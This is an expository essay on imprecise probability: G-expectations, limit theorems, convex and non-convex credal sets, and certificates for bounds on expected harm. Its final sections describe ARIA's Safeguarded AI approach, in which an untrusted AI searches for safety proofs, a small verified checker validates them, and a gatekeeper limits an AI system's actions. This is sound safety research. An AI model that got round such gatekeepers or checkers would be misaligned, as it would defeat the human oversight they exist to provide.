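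Hu and Peng gave a more elementary proof without control theory. They start with the linear expectations that the Hahn–Banach theorem provides. If functions of the path at a few fixed times decrease to 0, their G-expectations also decrease to 0, by moment bounds and the argument used earlier for tight sets. So each linear expectation is countably additive on such functions. Kolmogorov's extension theorem then joins the distributions for different sets of times into one distribution on whole paths, and the fourth-moment bound again gives continuity and tightness.

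Guo and Li also cite a result that the worst-case expectation stays the same when only volatilities that depend continuously on time and the past path are allowed. The strategy that gives the value 2/3 switches abruptly at zero, but strategies that switch gradually over a narrow enough band around zero give values arbitrarily close to 2/3.

Uncertainty about the drift, the average direction of movement, is easier to handle. Denis and colleagues note that all the distributions then typically have densities with respect to one ordinary Brownian motion, and an earlier functional of Peng's, the g-expectation, applies. With uncertain volatility there is no such reference distribution, which also restricts the G-expectation to limits of continuous functions of the path. These include every bounded continuous function but not every bounded measurable one, so a harm function with jumps may require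 working with the set of distributions directly.

### Uncertain means and weaker assumptions

Peng's central limit theorem requires a known mean, which is rare in practice. Guo and Li remove this requirement. Under each joint distribution, they subtract each result's conditional mean from it, as in the proof of the law of large numbers above. The sum of the remainders, divided by $\sqrt n$, has a G-normal limit whose $\overline\sigma^2$ and $\underline\sigma^2$ are the largest and smallest variances in the credal set. Their proof uses classical limit theorems for martingales instead of the smoothness theory of nonlinear equations.

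In the accident example, the variance of the harm in one run lies between 1.06 and 4.74, so the standard deviation lies between about 1.03 and 2.18. In the long run, the probability that total harm exceeds the sum of its conditional means can therefore be as high as $2.18/(1.03 + 2.18)$, or about 0.68. An ordinary central limit theorem with a constant variance would give 1/2.

Guo and Li also apply their theorem to a gambler who chooses between two slot machines, so the choices are made to help the gambler instead of to hurt them. In one example, both machines are fair, but one has stakes of 1 and the other has stakes of 2. If the gambler plays the larger stakes when behind and the smaller ones when ahead, the chance of finishing ahead tends to 2/3 as the number of plays grows, even though no strategy changes the expected winnings.

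Guo and Li mention error estimates for the central limit theorem by Song and by Krylov. Song uses Stein's method, a way of comparing a distribution with its limit. Krylov approximates the nonlinear equation on a grid, and his estimate also covers cases where the lower variance is zero. Guo and Li also report that Zhang found the exact moment condition under which the theorem holds.

Other work weakens independence. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Weak and strong law of large numbers*, study weakly negatively dependent variables. These only need to satisfy

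$$\overline{E}\big(\varphi(X+Y)\big)\le\overline{E}\Big(\overline{E}\big(\varphi(x+Y)\big)\big|_{x=X}\Big)$$

for bounded monotone functions $\varphi$. The nested calculation then gives an upper bound instead of the exact value, which is enough for bounding harm. For $p$ between 1 and 2, under a condition on moments of order $p$, Wei and colleagues show that the sum is unlikely to stray far outside the range of its possible total means. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the upper probability that it does so by more than $\varepsilon n^{1/p}$ tends to 0. With $p=1.5$ and a million results, $n^{1/p}$ is 10,000, whereas the ordinary law of large numbers, with $p=1$, controls only deviations proportional to a million.

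They also prove a strong law for effects that persist. Suppose each day's shock causes some harm that day, half as much the next day, a quarter as much the day after, and so on. The weights add up to 2, so under their conditions the long-run average harm stays between twice the lower and twice the upper mean of a shock, except on an event of upper probability zero.

### Are the bounds too cautious?

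Peng's independence rules out learning. If the earlier coin has a fixed bias between 0.4 and 0.6, the observed frequency after 10,000 tosses estimates that bias to within about 0.01. But if each toss is independent from the earlier ones in Peng's sense, the range for the next toss is still 0.4 to 0.6. The law of large numbers likewise allows the average to end up anywhere in that range, whatever the first 10,000 tosses looked like. The same problem arises with volatility. If volatility is constant, a short initial stretch of a continuously observed path is enough to determine it, and the correct answer is 1/2 rather than 2/3.

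A defender can reply that 2/3 is still a valid upper bound in that case, just as backward recursion gave a valid bound for the fixed coin. How much the bound rises when the standard deviation is allowed to change also depends on how wide its range is. If the range is 1 to 1.1, the upper probability is only about 0.524, so allowing for changes adds little. Allowing for changes does not raise the worst-case expectation of a convex or concave function of the final position.

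The larger set is also the right one if conditions can change in response to events. Market volatility often rises after prices fall, and operators may run a plant harder when it is behind schedule. In such cases the smaller set, which assumes constant parameters, leaves out the true distribution, so a bound computed from that set may be false.

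## What is lost when the set of distributions is not convex?

An upper expectation determines only the closed convex hull of the set it came from, so two sets with the same hull have the same upper expectation. Nothing is lost when the original set is closed and convex, but many natural sets are not. For example, an engineer may have two rival models and no reason to believe in a mixture of them, or may know that two events are independent without knowing their probabilities.

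Suppose we know that a coin always lands heads or always lands tails, but not which. Its probability $\theta$ of heads is 0 or 1, while the convex hull also contains every value in between, including the fair coin's 0.5. These extra values do not change the worst case for a bet on one toss. But suppose two independent tosses with the same $\theta$ cause a harm of 1 if they differ. The expected harm is then $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0 for both possible coins but 0.5 for the fair coin. Similarly, the variance of the number of heads in one toss is $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0 for both possible coins and 0.25 for the fair one.

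With a limit of 0.3 on expected harm, the hull therefore fails a test that the real coin is certain to pass. Backward recursion gives an even worse bound of 1 because, as with the coin of fixed but unknown bias, it allows the bias to be chosen again at each toss, so the tosses can be made to differ every time.

### Which properties survive

Consider a requirement that every distribution in the set must meet. If the distributions that meet it form a closed convex set, the requirement holds on the hull whenever it holds on the original set. If they do not form a convex set, some distributions $p$ and $q$ meet the requirement but a mixture of them does not. The set $\{p,q\}$ then satisfies the requirement and its hull does not. The two sets have the same upper expectation, so no test on that functional can distinguish them.

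A limit on the expectation of one fixed function survives, because $E_p[h]\le c$ is a linear inequality in $p$. An upper limit on a conditional probability looks nonlinear, since it involves a ratio. But if every distribution in the set gives $B$ positive probability, we can multiply by $p(B)$:

$$p(A\mid B)\le c\iff p(A\cap B)-c\,p(B)\le 0\iff E_p\big[1_B(1_A-c)\big]\le 0.$$

The last inequality is linear in $p$, and the same device gave the generalised Bayes rule. For example, let one model give $B$ probability 0.5 and $A\cap B$ probability 0.05, and let another give them 0.1 and 0.03. The conditional probabilities of $A$ given $B$ are then 0.1 and 0.3, and an equal mixture of the models gives a value between them, $0.04/0.3$, or about 0.13. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, reports that conditioning every member of a convex set produces another convex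 set.

| Requirement on every $p$ in the set | Survives taking the hull? |
|---|---|
| $E_p[f]\le 1$ and $E_p[g]\le 1$ | yes |
| $E_p[f]\le 1$ or $E_p[g]\le 1$ | no |
| $p(A\mid B)\le c$, where $p(B)>0$ throughout | yes |
| $A$ and $B$ are independent | no |
| Variance or entropy at least $c$ | yes |
| Variance or entropy at most $c$ | no |

Entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures how unpredictable an outcome is. It is 0 bits for a coin that always lands the same way and 1 bit for a fair coin. Mixing two distributions never lowers the entropy or the variance below the smaller of the two original values, but it can raise them above the larger. The distributions that satisfy a lower limit on entropy or variance therefore form a convex set, while those that satisfy an upper limit may not.

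The distributions under which $A$ and $B$ are independent do not form a convex set, because independence requires $p(A\mid B)$ to equal $p(A)$, which changes with $p$, rather than a fixed number. This makes the condition $p(A\cap B)=p(A)\,p(B)$ quadratic in $p$.

The "or" in the second row matters when an operator will find out which model is correct before acting. Suppose action 1 has an expected harm of 0.2 under the first model and 2 under the second, and action 2 has the reverse. An operator who knows the model can always choose the action with an expected harm of 0.2. Under the equal mixture, both actions have an expected harm of 1.1, so the statement "action 1 or action 2 has an expected harm below 1" holds for both models but not for every distribution in their convex hull.

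Since taking the hull only enlarges the set, all these errors are false alarms.

### The dispute over convexity

In 1987 Richard Jeffrey objected to Levi's rule of keeping every weighted average of two rival distributions, because it destroys judgments of independence. Cozman, in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, sets out his example. Let $X$ and $Y$ be 0 or 1. One distribution makes them independent, each with probability 1/3 of being 0, and another makes them independent with probability 2/3 each. In the equal mixture, both are 0 with probability

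$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac19+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac49=\tfrac5{18},$$

whereas independence would require $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. Learning that $X$ is 0 raises the probability that $Y$ is 0 from 1/2 to 5/9, although both of the original distributions treat $X$ as irrelevant to $Y$.

Levi knew about this conflict and, according to Cozman, replied that expectations depend only on the hull, so one may take the hull whenever necessary. He also defined a different relation, confirmational irrelevance, which requires only that the whole set of distributions for one variable stay the same after we learn the other. Jeffrey's example meets this requirement, because the probability that $Y$ is 0 ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 both before and after we learn $X$.

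The two notions can also disagree in the other direction. Cozman describes an example by de Campos and Moral with two distributions, one certain that both variables are 0 and the other certain that both are 1. The variables are independent under either distribution, since nothing is random. But if we learn that $Y$ is 0, the possible probabilities that $X$ is 0 shrink from the interval $[0,1]$ to the single value 1. This is like tossing a coin twice when we know that it always lands on the same side but not which side. The first toss tells us the result of the second. Cozman lists about a dozen definitions of independence for sets of distributions. One of them, strong independence, takes the convex hull of a set of distributions that each make the variables independent. He finds it the hardest to justify, because it is unclear why one should start from a non-convex idea and then take the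 hull.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, argued that convexity rules out natural and useful constraints, and that a person who insists on it may be open to something like a sure loss. They suggested that sets that need not be convex might be as tractable as convex ones. A later paper, *Set-based bayesianism* (1996), drops the convexity requirement but keeps Levi's own decision rule, E-admissibility. This rule admits an option if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set.

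Most researchers nevertheless saw no reason to go beyond convex sets, because they studied preferences between two options at a time. If a person prefers $f$ to $g$ only when $E_p[f]>E_p[g]$ for every $p$ in the set, two sets with the same extreme points lead to the same preferences. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* that choices among three or more options can distinguish such sets. They study choice functions, which take a set of options and return the admissible ones, and prove that under E-admissibility any two different sets of distributions give different choice functions.

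The proof constructs a menu that tests whether a distribution $p$ belongs to the set. Assume for simplicity that $p$ gives every state positive probability, and let $m$ be the smallest of these probabilities. The menu contains a sure payment of $m$ and, for each state $j$, a bet that pays $m/p_j$ in that state and nothing otherwise. Under $p$, every option has expected value $m$. Any other distribution $q$ gives some state $j$ a probability $q_j>p_j$, which makes the bet on that state worth more than $m$. The sure payment is therefore optimal only under $p$, so it is admissible exactly when $p$ belongs to the set.

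We can test whether a set contains the fair coin by offering a choice between a sure payment of 0.5, a bet that pays 1 on heads, and a bet that pays 1 on tails. Under each distribution in the original set, the coin always lands the same way, so one of the bets is certain to pay 1 and the sure payment is never best. The hull contains the fair coin, under which all three options have the same expected payoff, so the sure payment becomes admissible. Comparing the options in pairs does not reveal this difference, because for either set, no option is better than another under every distribution.

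Seidenfeld and colleagues also give a medical example. Treatment 1 has utility 1 if the patient is not allergic and 0 otherwise, and treatment 2 has the reverse. The third option is to use treatment 1 if the day is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny, with 0.01 subtracted from the utility in either case. Expert 1 gives allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine 0.2, and expert 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both experts consider allergy and weather independent.

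| Expected utility | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Decide by the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Equal mixture | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would pay to let the weather decide. But allergy and sunshine are correlated under the mixture, which makes the weather plan the best of the three. Convexity therefore makes that plan admissible, although both experts reject it and consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy.

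One limit of the example is that the doctor must choose a complete plan in advance. Seidenfeld and colleagues say that if the doctor can either treat now or pay to learn the weather first, the rules they endorse forbid paying, whether or not the set is convex. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, a later analysis of an example by Seidenfeld, finds that such a judgment of independence has very strong consequences, which one might use to argue for E-admissibility.

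The dispute also depends on the decision rule. Someone who ranks options by their worst-case expectation would take the sure 0.5 on the coin with either set, because each bet might pay nothing. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that this rule also ranks options the same way for a convex set and its closure. Suppose an event has a probability greater than 0.4 and at most 0.75. A bet that pays 1 if the event happens is better than a sure 0.4 under every distribution in the set, but the rule ranks the two equally because both have a worst-case expectation (an infimum) of 0.4.

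Choice functions keep the information that the upper expectation discards, but they do not replace the upper expectation. E-admissibility does not rank the options it permits, and it gives no single number to compare with a limit on harm.

### Enlarging the state

One remedy is to redefine the states so that the property becomes linear. For the coin, a state can be the result of two tosses. One possible distribution then gives two heads for certain, and the other gives two tails for certain. Under a mixture of them, we are unsure which coin we have, but the two tosses always agree, so the upper probability that they differ is 0.

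In general, replace each $p$ with the distribution of two independent draws $x$ and $y$ from $p$, and only then take the hull. Quadratic properties of $p$ are expectations on the enlarged space. For example,

$$\mathrm{Var}_p(f)=\tfrac12\,E_{p\otimes p}\big[(f(x)-f(y))^2\big],$$

where $p\otimes p$ is the distribution of the pair. Independence of $A$ and $B$ means that $1_{A\cap B}(x)-1_A(x)1_B(y)$ has expectation zero, so it holds throughout the original set exactly when the upper and lower expectations of this function are both zero.

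With ten outcomes, making a property of degree six linear takes six draws, which have a million possible states. Finding the worst case also becomes harder, because we must maximise a polynomial, rather than a linear expression, over the original set. Entropy is not a polynomial, so no finite number of draws makes it linear.

Adding a model label to the state also works for entropy. If the state is a pair $(\theta,x)$, where $\theta$ identifies the model and $x$ is the outcome, the function $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ has the entropy of $p_\theta$ as its expectation under model $\theta$. Its upper expectation is the largest entropy in the original set. For the operator with two actions, a function equal to the harm of action 1 under the label "first model" and the harm of action 2 under "second model" gives the correct worst case of 0.2. But the functional now stores every model separately, so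 it no longer summarises them. A continuous parameter also makes the state space infinite.

### Naming the unknowns

Labels are more useful in a program, where several unknowns can affect different steps. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) name each unknown and treat a program as a function from the values of its unknowns to distributions over results. This function keeps the distributions separate. We can still get a convex set from it by allowing every probability distribution over the values of the unknowns.

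In one example, a fair coin selects one of two branches, and the result is red, green or blue. The heads branch returns red if an unknown $x$ is true and green if it is false. The tails branch returns red if its unknown is true and blue if it is false. If both branches use $x$, the result is either red for certain or an even chance of green and blue, and the convex set is the line segment between these two distributions. If the branches use separate unknowns, the set also contains an even chance of red and green and an even chance of red and blue.

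Without names, ordinary rules for rewriting programs make these two programs equal. We can move the unknown past the coin flip into both branches, rename it in one branch, and then move the two unknowns back out. The mistake occurs inside the branches, where nothing records whether the two unknowns are the same. The convex-set model of programs avoids the contradiction by giving up the rule that lets us reorder unrelated steps. With names, Liell-Cock and Staton keep that rule, because an unknown called $a_1$ cannot be renamed $a_2$. They prove that composing programs in their model never gives a larger convex set than in the standard model, and sometimes gives a smaller one. They also prove that their theory is maximal, meaning that adding further equations between programs would either equate different convex sets or break the rules of composition.

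ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) describes a workshop where researchers considered named unknowns for models of real-world systems. The report leaves open how to implement the names and whether they would help in practice. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, answer part of this with IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. IMP turns a program into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no choices. Ordinary coin flips have fixed probabilities in the graph, while the probabilities of unknowns are not fixed until the user asks a question.

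Suppose red scores 0, green 10 and blue −10. With one shared unknown, the expected score is 0, because green and blue are equally likely. With separate unknowns, it can be anything from −5 to 5.

IMP offers three ways to compute such ranges, each with its own cost:

- Exact enumeration tries both values of every unknown, so $k$ unknowns require $2^k$ calculations. Computing tight bounds is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.
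- Interval arithmetic needs one pass, but it can lose the link between two uses of an unknown. For the program with a shared unknown it returns −5 to 5 instead of 0.
- Gradient search adjusts the free probabilities step by step and can stop at a value that is not the true extreme. In a test on urns with more and more colours, it stayed accurate only up to nine colours.

The user must also say what a repeated name means. IMP rejects a program that makes two draws in a row with the same name, because they could be one result used twice or two tosses with the same unknown bias. To model the coin that always lands the same way, the user draws the unknown once and uses its value for both tosses.

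Naming the unknowns does not preserve nonlinear properties such as variance if the calculation then takes the convex hull. Gradient search lets the probability of each unknown range from 0 to 1, so the largest variance it could find for the coin is 0.25, at a probability of one half. Getting the correct value, 0, requires calculating the variance separately for each value of the unknown. *Early announcement* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) also leaves open how to handle loops that introduce an unlimited number of unknowns.

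### Keeping separate paths apart

Another approach is to keep sets of distributions without adding their mixtures. Varacca and Winskel, in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, show that the obvious way of doing this breaks sequential composition. Consider three commands:

1. Set $X$ to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each.
2. Set $X$ to 0.
3. Let an adversary set $X$ to 0 or 1.

If we combine commands 2 and 3 first, the adversary can respond differently to the two results of the coin flip, so the possible final distributions are "0 for certain", "1 for certain" and an even chance of each. If we combine commands 1 and 2 first, the two paths merge into a single state with probability 1, so the adversary makes only one choice and the even chance is no longer possible. The program's meaning would therefore depend on where we put the brackets.

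Convex sets solve this by always including the mixtures. Varacca's indexed valuations instead keep the paths separate. Each is a list of outcomes with probabilities in which the same outcome can appear more than once. After commands 1 and 2, the list contains two entries for 0, each with probability 1/2. The adversary can choose separately for each entry, so both ways of combining the commands give the same result.

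Varacca and Winskel prove that the non-convex model describes an adversary who remembers the path but cannot randomise, while the convex model describes one who can randomise. In the non-convex model, a demonic choice between 0 and 1 has only two possible distributions, so a biased coin does not refine it, although it does in McIver and Morgan's model.

The drawback is that a list with two entries of probability 1/2 for the same outcome differs from a list with one entry of probability 1. Flipping a coin and ignoring the result therefore changes the meaning of a program, and $n$ such flips produce $2^n$ entries. We also cannot reorder unrelated steps in the combined model, as Liell-Cock and Staton point out.

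A non-convex set also does not reliably exclude the mixtures. If the program flips an unrelated fair coin before the adversary chooses, the adversary can pick 0 after heads and 1 after tails, which makes 0 and 1 equally likely again. A named unknown is therefore the better model for the coin that always lands the same way, because its value stays the same whatever else the program flips.

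## When can a bound on expected harm be checked on the functional alone?

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals in AI safety, treats a system as correct if, for every model in a class, the probability of harm from deploying it stays within a societal limit $c$. It describes credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining probability with choices that have no probabilities. If the harm function $h$ is 1 in harmful states and 0 elsewhere, the criterion is $\overline{E}(h)\le c$.

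Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI* that testing an AI model on a finite list of questions reveals little about how it behaves on untested inputs. He wants a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. He proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the problem into three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the model. Formally, the world model gives a set of distributions over the next state and observation for each state and action, and they mention credal sets as one option. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Level 9 requires a sound bound, meaning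 the true probability of failure in the model never exceeds the verifier's figure.

ARIA has since dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to build models and search for proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to gain many of these abilities anyway. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the planned applications also moved from physical systems such as power grids towards cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million.

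In *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, but she keeps the mathematical aims. The modelling language must still handle uncertainty with and without probabilities, specifications can be upper bounds on the probability of harm, and proofs must come with certificates that a simple program can check. The new applications may need less of this theory at first. For example, a proof that software never reaches a forbidden state is the special case where the credal set contains every distribution over inputs and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.

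### A certificate for the bound

Evidence seldom gives the whole functional. More often it gives a finite list of limits on expectations, $E_p[g_i]\le b_i$ for $i=1,\dots,k$. A lower limit on the expectation of $g$ fits this form as an upper limit on that of $-g$. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of distributions that satisfy every limit, and suppose we find a constant $c$ and multipliers $\lambda_i\ge 0$ with

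$$h(x)\ \le\ c+\sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i\,g_i(x)\quad\text{in every state }x.$$

Taking expectations under any $p$ in $\mathcal{M}$ gives

$$E_p[h]\ \le\ c+\sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i\,b_i.$$

The numbers $c,\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ are a certificate for this bound.

In the three-outcome example, let $g_1$ be 1 for a minor accident and $g_2$ be 1 for a severe one, with limits 0.3 and 0.05. The earlier split of the harm function, $h=g_1+10\,g_2$, is a certificate with multipliers 1 and 10 and $c=0$. It proves the bound $0.3+10\times0.05=0.8$.

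Checking a certificate takes one comparison per state and one sum, however hard the certificate was to find. Dalrymple therefore wants an untrusted, advanced AI system to search for the proof and a small, formally verified program to check it.

The multipliers also show how much each piece of evidence matters. If the upper limit on severe accidents rises from 0.05 to 0.07, the bound rises by $10\times 0.02 = 0.2$, to 1. The same rise in the upper limit on minor accidents adds only 0.02. The lower limits on both probabilities have multiplier zero, so the bound would hold even if they were wrong.

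A certificate also works on infinite state spaces, provided the expectations exist, and there is no need to check tightness first. For chemical spills with a mean of at most 5 tonnes, the certificate for the earlier bound of 0.01 on the probability of a spill of 500 tonnes or more has a single multiplier, $1/500$.

In its call, ARIA also asks for certificates for statements that join linear inequalities between probabilities with "and" and "or". A single inequality, such as $p(A)\le 2p(B)$, is the bound $E_p[1_A-2\cdot 1_B]\le 0$. If the inequalities are joined with "and", we can check each one separately. If they are joined with "or", different models may satisfy different alternatives, as with the operator's two actions, so we may have to divide the class into pieces and check a separate functional for each. Nonlinear requirements, such as an upper bound on variance, need the methods of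 the previous section.

Dalrymple's example specification counts an injury only if the person would have escaped it had the AI done nothing. A harm function can express this only if each state includes both what happens with the AI and what would have happened without it. Suppose a person has a 10 per cent chance of injury in either case. Those two probabilities don't determine the chance that the AI is responsible for an injury, which is 0 if the same circumstances cause both injuries and 10 per cent if the two injuries never occur together.

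### Why the best certificate is exact

Finding $\overline{E}(h)$ is a linear program like the ones for polytopes of transition probabilities, and its dual is the search for the best certificate. The constant $c$ is the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. If $\mathcal{M}$ is non-empty, the two programs have the same optimal value:

$$\overline{E}(h)=\min\Big\{c+\sum_i\lambda_i b_i:\ \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \ h\le c+\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\ \text{in every state}\Big\}.$$

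The correspondence between sets and functionals gives a short proof for finite state spaces. Call the right-hand side $F(h)$. We have already seen that $F(f)\ge p\cdot f$ for every $p$ in $\mathcal{M}$. $F$ also has Peng's four properties:

- A certificate for $f$ also works for any smaller function, so $F$ is monotone.
- Adding certificates for $f$ and $g$ gives one for $f+g$, so $F$ is subadditive.
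- Multiplying a certificate by a positive number scales its bound by that number.
- A constant is its own certificate, and no certificate can give a bound below it.

$F$ is therefore the upper expectation of $\mathcal{M}(F)$, the set of distributions that respect its bounds. This set contains $\mathcal{M}$. Conversely, taking the multiplier 1 on $g_i$ gives $F(g_i)\le b_i$, so every member of $\mathcal{M}(F)$ satisfies the evidence and belongs to $\mathcal{M}$. The two sets are therefore equal, and $F$ is the upper expectation of $\mathcal{M}$.

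This is Walley's natural extension, the most cautious set of prices compatible with a list. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, write it for buying prices as

$$\underline{E}(f)=\sup\Big\{\alpha:\ f-\alpha\ge\sum_i\lambda_i\big(f_i-\underline{P}(f_i)\big),\ \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the number of units of gamble $f_i$ that the person buys at the listed price. Setting $f=-h$, $f_i=-g_i$ and $\underline{P}(f_i)=-b_i$ turns this into the formula for harm, with the sign reversed.

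Contradictory evidence makes certificates worthless, as it did the bounds for intersections. Suppose one study limits the probability of a severe accident to at most 0.05 and another puts it at 0.1 or more. Adding 1,000 to the multipliers on both limits leaves the function on the right unchanged, because $1000\,g_2-1000\,g_2=0$. But it changes the bound by $1000\times(0.05-0.1)=-50$, so we could "prove" that expected harm is at most −49.2. A checker should therefore also ask for a distribution that satisfies all the limits.

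Testing for avoiding sure loss means finding such a distribution or showing that none exists. Nakharutai and colleagues compared three standard algorithms for this test on randomly generated problems. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered for small problems, but for large ones their improved primal-dual method was at least three times faster than the others.

### Errors in the safe direction

Suppose a functional $G$ is never below the true worst-case expectation $\overline{E}$, so $\overline{E}(f)\le G(f)$ for every $f$. If $G(h)\le 1$, then $\overline{E}(h)\le 1$, so we can test $G$ in place of $\overline{E}$. $G$ need not be sublinear or come from any set of distributions. If $G(h)$ exceeds 1, the test is inconclusive, because $\overline{E}(h)$ may still be below 1. Overestimates make the bound less precise but never false, which is why Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want the world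 model to over-approximate the possible effects where feasible.

Rounding errors in a certificate are easy to repair by raising $c$. Suppose a solver returns the multipliers 0.99 and 9.98 in the accident example instead of 1 and 10. With $c=0$, the right-hand side falls short of the harm by 0.01 for a minor accident and by 0.02 for a severe one. Raising $c$ to 0.02 covers both shortfalls and gives a valid bound of $0.02+0.297+0.499=0.816$.

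The same reasoning works across several steps. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ lie above the worst-case expectations of two successive steps, then

$$\overline{E}_1(\overline{E}_2(f))\ \le\ \overline{E}_1(G_2(f))\ \le\ G_1(G_2(f)),$$

where the first inequality uses only monotonicity. If each step overstates its value by at most $\varepsilon$, $n$ steps overstate the total by at most $n\varepsilon$, because adding a constant to a function adds the same constant to its upper expectation. An error of 0.001 per step therefore costs at most 0.1 over 100 steps. For loops, an inductive upper bound avoids this accumulation by covering every round at once.

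Missing evidence also produces errors in the safe direction, as long as we keep every distribution that the known limits allow. *Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions* (2012) calls it prudent to use the largest possible credal set. *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016) studies how much precision this loses when a functional is known only at finitely many functions. Its method must examine every extreme point of the approximating set, which takes less computation when few values are known. That is also when the error matters most.

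Leaving out distributions causes the opposite error. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) builds credal sets from a neural network's predictions. Computing all the extreme points means going through every ordering of the classes, more than 3.6 million for ten classes, so the method keeps only two extreme points per class, or 20 in total. This may be enough for classification, but the smaller set can understate the worst case. In the accident example, dropping the corner with $m=0.3$ and $s=0.05$ lowers the apparent worst case from 0.8 to 0.6, so the operation would wrongly pass a limit of 0.7.

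### Which representation suits which task?

| Task | More convenient | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Combining successive steps | Functional | Each step needs only the next step's values |
| Proving a bound | Functional | A few multipliers are enough |
| Refuting a bound | Set | One bad distribution is a counterexample |
| Fitting to data | Set | Each distribution gives the data a probability |
| Intersecting sources of evidence | Set | The lists of limits can simply be merged |

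A counterexample is often more useful to an engineer than a failed proof. For example, when severe accidents could have a probability of 0.09, the distribution with expected harm 1.2 showed which circumstances break the limit. A modeller fitting to data can also discard individual distributions that make the observations too unlikely. The upper probability of the observations is a single number for the whole set, so it doesn't show which distributions to discard.

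The amount of computation needed to use a set depends on how it is stored. *Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions* distinguishes a list of linear constraints from a list of extreme points, or vertices. The constraint list is short whenever there is little evidence, and certificates also use it, so it serves both representations. *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) points out that with a list of vertices, one can find a worst case just by scanning the list instead of calling a linear-programming solver. This is attractive if there are few vertices and many harm functions to test.

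But the list of vertices can be very long. Limits on the probabilities of events can produce up to $s!$ vertices on $s$ states, and limits on general expectations can produce arbitrarily many even on a small state space. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) shows that the number can grow exponentially even when the only limits are intervals on the probabilities of single outcomes. *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* states that listing $v$ vertices in $d$ dimensions from $n$ constraints takes time of order $n^2dv$. For the earlier state with 20 successors and 184,756 vertices, that is about six billion operations, whereas sorting the 20 successors gives the worst case directly.

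For a model with many steps, it therefore makes sense to keep the evidence for each step as a list of constraints, pass only upper expectations between steps, and recover a distribution when a bound fails. If the uncertainty is not rectangular, the resulting bound is still valid but may be loose.

### Is the true distribution in the set?

No certificate can show that the credal set contains the true distribution. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions. She wants people to audit these carefully and software to monitor whether new observations fit the model.

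Monitoring can refute a model. If the probability of a severe accident is at most 0.05 in every run, five or more severe accidents in 20 runs have an upper probability of about 0.003, so such a record would be strong evidence that the limit is wrong. Monitoring is much weaker for rare disasters. If the model's limit on a disaster's probability is one in a million but the true probability is one in a thousand, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disaster in 1,000 runs.

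Contamination leaves a margin for model error by giving weight $\delta$ to the possibility that the accident model is completely wrong. The worst-case expected harm is then $0.8(1-\delta)+10\delta$, which stays within the limit of 1 if $\delta$ is at most about 0.022. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give a similar rule for longer runs. If a policy is certain to meet its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this lower bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000.

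These margins depend on numbers that also need justification, and the first margin still assumes that no outcome is worse than 10. Any outcome the modeller did not think of is missing from the state space. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers defeated by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had not covered.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model, arguing that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The second argument seems weaker, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety bound has to cover every route to harm. For people and other systems that are hard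 to predict, they suggest allowing a set of behaviours and checking the specification for each. This makes the model more credible but loosens the bound.

### Is the harm function right, and will the system change the world it was modelled in?

If the harm function is wrong by at most 0.1 in every state, the upper expectation is wrong by at most 0.1. If the function overstates harm, a bound that holds for it also holds for the true harm, because the upper expectation is monotone. When several harm functions are plausible, one can require the bound to hold for each, or more cautiously, for the function that takes their largest value in each state.

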